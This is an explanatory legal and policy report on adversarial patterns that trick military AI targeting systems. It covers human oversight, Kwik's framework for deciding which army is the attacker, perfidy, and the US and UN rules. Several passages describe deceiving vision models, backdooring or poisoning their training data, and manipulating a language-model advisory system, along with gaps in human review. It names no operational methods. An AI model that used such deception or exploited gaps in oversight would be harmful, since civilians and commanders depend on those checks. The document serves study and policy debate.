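Many analysts regard human oversight as the main check on deception, but how well it works depends on which error the software makes. An operator who has to approve each target and can see it clearly should reject most false ones, such as a shopper with a toy turtle that the software mistakes for a soldier with a rifle, or a patterned sheet on an empty field that it mistakes for a tank. Approval is therefore most useful against attempts to cause friendly fire or turn a weapon on civilians, although two armies' tanks may look much alike in a poor picture.

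Human approval is much less useful against patches that hide objects, because operators receive an approval request only when the software has detected something. In RAND's scenario, people review the positive detections and have time to examine only a small share of the remaining data. They may never see a truck that the software misses, unless somebody is watching the raw video.

Soldiers whom the software mislabels as Red Cross staff are an intermediate case. An operator could correct the label if the screen shows rejected targets as well as proposed ones. The same applies when the software detects a crowd of civilians that isn't there, unless the weapon cancels the attack before an operator can review the decision.

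Some operators may not see an image. The Lieber Institute post describes decision-support systems that use a language model to advise commanders, and warns that an enemy could manipulate the model into giving bad advice. A commander who reads only a written recommendation cannot notice a strange pattern in the image it was based on.

Human approval of targets can become a formality when there is too little time to review them. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the US Air Force wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour. One person reviewing all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, while 50 people sharing the work would have three minutes for each. Whether human review remains meaningful at that pace therefore depends partly on the number of reviewers.

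The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* suggests that there may be too few people to review targets properly. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of a campaign, and that the military had underfunded human review of lethal decisions. One of the targets was a school, and reviewers had missed a note identifying it as one. The error did not involve an adversarial pattern, but reviewers who miss a written note may also miss a deceptive sticker or patch.

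An operator who supervises many drones depends on the software to point out trucks. Ukraine was aiming to build 10 million drones in 2026, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist. The article predicts that AI will take over more of the work as drones multiply, and that tricks against machine vision will therefore become more common.

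Jamming can cut a drone off from its human operator. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* notes that onboard AI makes drones less dependent on constant human control, and so harder to stop with electronic warfare. But if a drone carries on after losing its link, there may be nobody able to correct its software. An enemy could jam the link on purpose, then use a pattern to mislead the drone. This would matter most if nobody had chosen the target before the link was lost.

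Fast automatic weapons don't all raise the same concern. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) contrast drones that circle in search of targets, and future swarms of them, with purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. They report that the defensive systems, which fire only at objects, are not considered problematic. The sentry guns in Kwik's market story are also defensive, but unlike Iron Dome they have to identify soldiers by appearance, and nobody checks the identification before they fire.

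## Legal analysis of a deceived weapon

When a pattern makes a weapon kill the wrong people, either the army that deployed the weapon or the army that made the pattern could be responsible. No treaty deals specifically with such patterns, so lawyers have to apply the general law of armed conflict. Most legal writing has concentrated on the weapon's user and paid little attention to the enemy who deceives it. Kwik tries to fill that gap with a method for deciding which side has the duties of an attacker.

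### Attacks, ruses and perfidy

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires armies to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack are practical steps to reduce that harm, such as checking that a target is military or waiting until fewer civilians are nearby.

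An army has to weigh civilian harm in this way only when it carries out an attack, which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Since cyber operations became common, lawyers have increasingly read that definition as covering acts that aren't violent in themselves, such as running computer code, if their effects are violent. On that reading, putting up a sticker could also be an attack.

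An army that isn't attacking has lighter duties. It must still take constant care to spare civilians and protect those under its control from the effects of fighting, but it doesn't have to weigh expected civilian losses against military advantage.

Deceiving the enemy is usually lawful. Camouflage, decoys and false signals are ruses, which the protocol permits as long as they break no other rule. Perfidy is different because it exploits the law's protections. A soldier commits it by leading an enemy to believe that the law protects the soldier from attack, intending to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender and then shooting is the classic example. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A separate rule forbids misusing the red cross emblem, even if no attack follows.

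### Who attacked the market?

In Kwik's story about the toy turtles in the Lieber Institute post, Alpha is the occupying army whose sentry guns shot the villagers, and Beta is the opponent that had the turtles handed out. Alpha's guns had never before mistaken a villager for a soldier, and Alpha investigated for weeks before finding the cause.

Alpha's excuse is that it didn't know about the pattern when its guns fired the shots, and Beta's is that it made the pattern but never controlled the guns. If both excuses were legally valid, neither side would have had an attacker's duties towards the villagers.

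Kwik's framework sorts deceptions into five strategies by what the deceiver wants and can foresee. A false positive makes the weapon fire at something it should not, and a false negative makes it fail to fire at something it was meant to hit.

| Strategy | What the deceiver wants | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon fires on its own side | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon fires on civilians | Yes |
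| Agnostic false positive | The weapon fires at anything except the real target | Yes, if death, injury or damage is foreseeable |
| False negative | The weapon misses or spares the real target | Usually not |
| Random drop | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

An attack in this sense isn't necessarily unlawful. Beta may destroy Alpha's tanks, including by making Alpha's own guns fire on them. But since this counts as Beta's attack, Beta has to consider any civilians near the tanks and should, if possible, trigger the error when few people are nearby.

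The turtles cause a false positive in which Alpha's system mistakes civilians for targets. Because Beta wanted the villagers to die, Kwik regards handing out the figurines as an attack by Beta, carried out with Alpha's guns. It violates the protocol's ban on attacking civilians and may be a war crime.

If Beta had only wanted the guns to waste ammunition, its strategy would have been agnostic. The result would hardly change, though, because anyone who gives people objects that an armed machine will mistake for rifles can foresee that the machine will shoot those people. Under Kwik's framework, Beta would still be the attacker, and the attack would almost certainly be unlawful.

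Alpha also keeps some responsibility. It must monitor its guns, make them resistant to deception and intervene if they unexpectedly endanger civilians. Kwik limits this duty to deceptions that the user can foresee and identify. That limit helps Alpha's case on the first shots, since people could not see the pattern, but it helps less on the later ones. Dozens of villagers died, and a court would want to know why nobody switched the guns off after the first few deaths.

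The time between the deception and the harm also affects whether the deception counts as an attack. If Beta tampers with a weapon's training data a month before Alpha deploys the weapon, Beta may not know where it will be used, and Kwik doubts that the tampering is an attack. A backdoor that Beta triggers at a chosen moment is the clearest case of an attack. A pattern on a real object often falls between the two, since its maker knows where it is but may not know when a weapon will detect it.

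### When harm is foreseeable but not intended

Lawyers disagree more about deceptions that only divert a weapon. Suppose Beta paints its tanks with a pattern that makes Alpha's drones dive at something else nearby, then sends the tanks down a road that runs through a village. Beta doesn't care what the drones hit instead.

Kwik starts from the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts. Its section on hacking says that a person who takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use to the extent of that control. A hacker who only interferes with the weapon also becomes responsible if they choose its targets, or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the hacker merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual says the interference may breach the general duties of care. This suggests that the weapon's user remains the attacker.

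Kwik goes further and would give Beta the attacker's duties whenever such harm is foreseeable, because Beta may be the only side able to protect the villagers. Alpha may be unable to detect the pattern before the drone dives.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, takes a narrower view. In earlier work that Kwik discusses, Boothby calls redirecting violence away from its intended target a "parry". A parry doesn't make the defender an attacker, because the defender isn't using the weapon as its own. Even Boothby would probably not count the turtles as a parry, since Beta decided what kind of person the guns would shoot.

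Boothby returned to the question in August 2026 in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, a comment on a new research project by Kwik. Boothby sees a strong argument that a defender who takes complete control of a weapon and turns it on the army that fired it has become the attacker. Merely deflecting the weapon, without giving it a new target, is hard to describe as a violent act. Boothby expects many cases in between to be difficult and offers these thoughts only as preliminary.

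The comment also raises problems that Kwik's five strategies don't settle. A deflected missile might land in a neutral country, and lawyers would have to decide which side, if either, had unlawfully used force against that country. A defensive system run by AI might also deflect a weapon that had chosen its own target, and send it into civilians. Boothby asks whether criminal law could sensibly apply to anyone in that case.

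The two views differ less than they seem to in the case of the tanks in the village. Under either view, Beta may not use the pattern where the drones will obviously hit a crowded street. Under Kwik's view, Beta must also estimate the likely civilian losses, weigh them against the value of saving the tanks and, if feasible, wait until the tanks are on an empty road.

Any legal test based on foresight has a drawback with computed patterns, because their makers seldom know how the target model will respond. Most of the patterns that researchers tried on production cars had no effect. An army that never tests its pattern can say, perhaps honestly, that it did not foresee the result. Kwik's category of recklessness, in which the deceiver suspected harm and went ahead anyway, covers part of this problem, but an army can still defend itself too easily by pleading ignorance.

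### Striped trucks

The stripes on Russian trucks are a much easier case. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, they are meant to keep drones from detecting the trucks, which is a false negative. Ordinary camouflage has the same purpose and is a lawful ruse.

Kwik mentions a broader reading under which a hiding pattern could count as an attack. The lawyer Nils Melzer has argued that hostilities include acts that directly harm an enemy's military operations or capacity, and preventing its drones from detecting targets might do that. But calling the pattern an attack would have little effect, since a drone that overlooks a truck doesn't usually hurt anybody.

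This could change if the drone chose its own targets. It might overlook the striped truck, continue along the road and strike a civilian van. An army that knew its paint regularly had this effect would be using something closer to an agnostic false positive. Nobody has reported this effect, and a human operator normally chooses the Hornet's targets.

The stripes also don't imitate anything the law protects. Painting an army truck to look like an ambulance would break the rules on emblems even if no drone were present.

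### Can anyone betray a machine?

In Kwik's hardest case, patterned sunglasses make an autonomous tank label Beta's soldiers as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up and destroy it. Wearing Red Cross uniforms to deceive a human crew and then killing them would plainly be perfidy. But here the sunglasses look ordinary, and no person has been deceived.

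It is unclear whether the "adversary" whose trust the protocol protects has to be human. On one reading, the tank's software carries out Alpha's will, so deceiving the software deceives Alpha. Kwik prefers to read the rule as concerning only people, since a machine running its program can't be deceived. The wording supports Kwik, because confidence and belief are states of mind, but the rule's purpose supports the first reading. If soldiers often escaped attack by getting a weapon to label them "Red Cross", developers would have good reason to make weapons ignore that label, and real medical staff would lose their protection.

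The analysis would change if a person supervised the weapon. If the software shows the label to an operator who then cancels the strike, the pattern has deceived a human through the screen, and Kwik thinks the case for perfidy is stronger. The same sunglasses could therefore be lawful against a fully autonomous tank but unlawful against a supervised one. This result is odd because an army would have legal protection against the trick only if it kept a person in charge.

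Beta's knowledge matters as well. Beta's engineers can't see the labels the tank assigns, so they may know only that the soldiers come back alive, not whether the tank labelled them "Red Cross", "civilian" or "tree". Kwik distinguishes a specific false negative, where the deceiver aims for a protected label, from an agnostic one, where any label except "soldier" will do. Intent to abuse the law's protection is easier to show in the first case.

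The legal analysis also depends on what the soldiers do next. The protocol's ban on perfidy covers killing, injuring and capturing, so if they only slip past the tank, they have committed at most what lawyers call simple perfidy. The rule on emblems doesn't clearly prohibit this either, since nobody is displaying a red cross.

A similar question is whether it counts as human shielding to fake the presence of civilians so that the enemy calls off an attack as disproportionate. Kwik doubts that it does, because it puts no real civilian in danger, but accepts that others could reasonably disagree. A group of experts is now drafting a manual on AI in warfare. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026), the manual will set out a range of reasonable views instead of a single position, so it may record such disagreements without resolving them.

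### Proving what the deceiver meant

Kwik's framework is mainly meant to help an army acting in good faith decide what it may do. It is harder to apply after the fact, because investigators can't observe what the deceiver knew. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique, as criminal courts infer it from other evidence. A backdoor, for example, gives its designer so much control that the result was almost certainly deliberate.

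Printed patterns are weaker evidence. Like the *ShapeShifter* signs, they often fail to produce the label their designer chose, so the weapon may record a different one. A pattern meant only to hide a soldier could produce "Red Cross" by chance. Investigators would need the object itself, the weapon's software as it was on that day and the video. Alpha probably holds all three, but may be reluctant to publish them if they show that its guns were badly tested.

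### What the weapon's user has to expect

An attacker must take account of what the enemy is likely to do. By December 2026, given the published experiments, the tyres on Russian bombers and the striped trucks, it is easy to foresee that an enemy might use deceptive patterns, though a particular new pattern may be hard to foresee. The attacker's duty is therefore mostly to prepare for patterns it hasn't yet seen.

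That preparation starts with the legal review. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon can be lawful even if it can be deceived, since smoke can mislead a guided bomb and a false report can mislead a pilot. But a reviewer has to know what the weapon does when deceived, because a drone that strikes a bus by mistake raises serious legal problems, while one that fails to recognize a truck and flies on raises few.

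Ordinary tests may not supply this information. For instance, the main measure in DARPA's SABER exercises doesn't separately count how often a deceived system engages something it shouldn't. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides land, sea and air scenarios for practising such reviews. It deliberately leaves the legal conclusions to each state, and a state could add a deceptive pattern to any of the scenarios.

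Frequent retraining makes legal reviews harder. If developers respond to new paint by updating the detector every week, the weapon soon runs different software from the version the lawyers approved. A full review of every update would slow the response to deception, but an update that helps the weapon find more striped trucks might also cause it to hit more civilian vans. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new version against a fixed set of civilian vehicles and do a full review only if the results change significantly.

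Commanders have to guard against failures that the legal review can't predict. They can restrict a weapon to an area without civilians, limit how long it operates, require a person to approve each strike and suspend its use after an unexplained error. Limits on area are particularly useful because they work even if recognition fails completely. For example, a sentry gun that covers only a fenced minefield can't fire on people at a market, even if a deceptive object makes it classify them as targets.

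Amoroso and colleagues argue that deception strengthens the case for human control. They describe the operator as a fail-safe, since a person wouldn't make the strange mistakes that computed patterns cause. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a weapon that meets this requirement in testing may suddenly fail it when an adversary deceives it. Because nobody knows how many such weaknesses remain, they favour a precautionary approach with a high standard of human control.

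They also warn that an attacker can mislead the operator. In one experiment they describe, a classifier correctly labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck, but the software that explains its answers attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on that explanation might reject a correct answer, and a similar attack might make a wrong one look convincing.

The argument is weaker for hidden trucks than for the turtles, because an operator may never see the trucks, but hidden trucks also matter less in law. The argument also needs a threshold. Every current vision model can be deceived in some way, so a ban on any weapon that an attack could make unpredictable would cover nearly all weapons that rely on one. A ban on weapons whose harm the user can't limit would be narrower and easier to apply.

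Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control for weapons to record each engagement automatically, so that inspectors could check whether a person had been in control. Such records would also help with the problem of proof, since they could preserve the picture that deceived the weapon.

### The American directive

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is more explicit about deception than most public policies. It requires testing to show that autonomous weapons work as intended in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use realistic, practicable countermeasures. That description covers a patch that an enemy could print and put on a truck, but probably not an attack that changes every pixel of an image file.

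The directive is internal policy, not a treaty, so the department can change it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, which could affect which systems have to meet the requirement. In June 2026 a memorandum from President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and protected from unauthorised interference. It is unclear whether paint on an enemy's truck would count as interference, since the enemy never touches the system.

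### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group came closest to addressing deception in one of its 2019 guiding principles, under which states acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. Kwik cites it as an example of how interference comes up in these debates, usually as a problem for the weapon's owner.

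The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not mention an enemy deceiving the weapon, but several of its provisions would still apply. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and it calls for legal reviews, realistic testing and a new review after significant changes to how the weapon identifies targets. Its only reference to countermeasures is in a clause that lets states keep a few otherwise unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures to them.

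The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that its safeguards are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Those circumstances could include an enemy trying to mislead the weapon, but the chair didn't say so in the summary.

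The draft lost some of the language most relevant to deception in the last days of the talks. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate still welcomed its safeguards on reliability, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Although the text never mentioned stickers, the omission matters here because a weapon that a sticker can mislead has, above all, a reliability problem.

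The agreed elements don't create new legal duties. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which like the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, said each country would conduct legal reviews based on its own obligations. The same weapon could therefore face different reviews in different countries.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. In its proposals to the experts, the ICRC (2026) had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would prevent the killings in Kwik's market without any rule on deception, because the sentry guns would be illegal.

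Published accounts of the new mandate don't mention deceptive patterns. A state could propose a rule on them before the mandate ends in 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.
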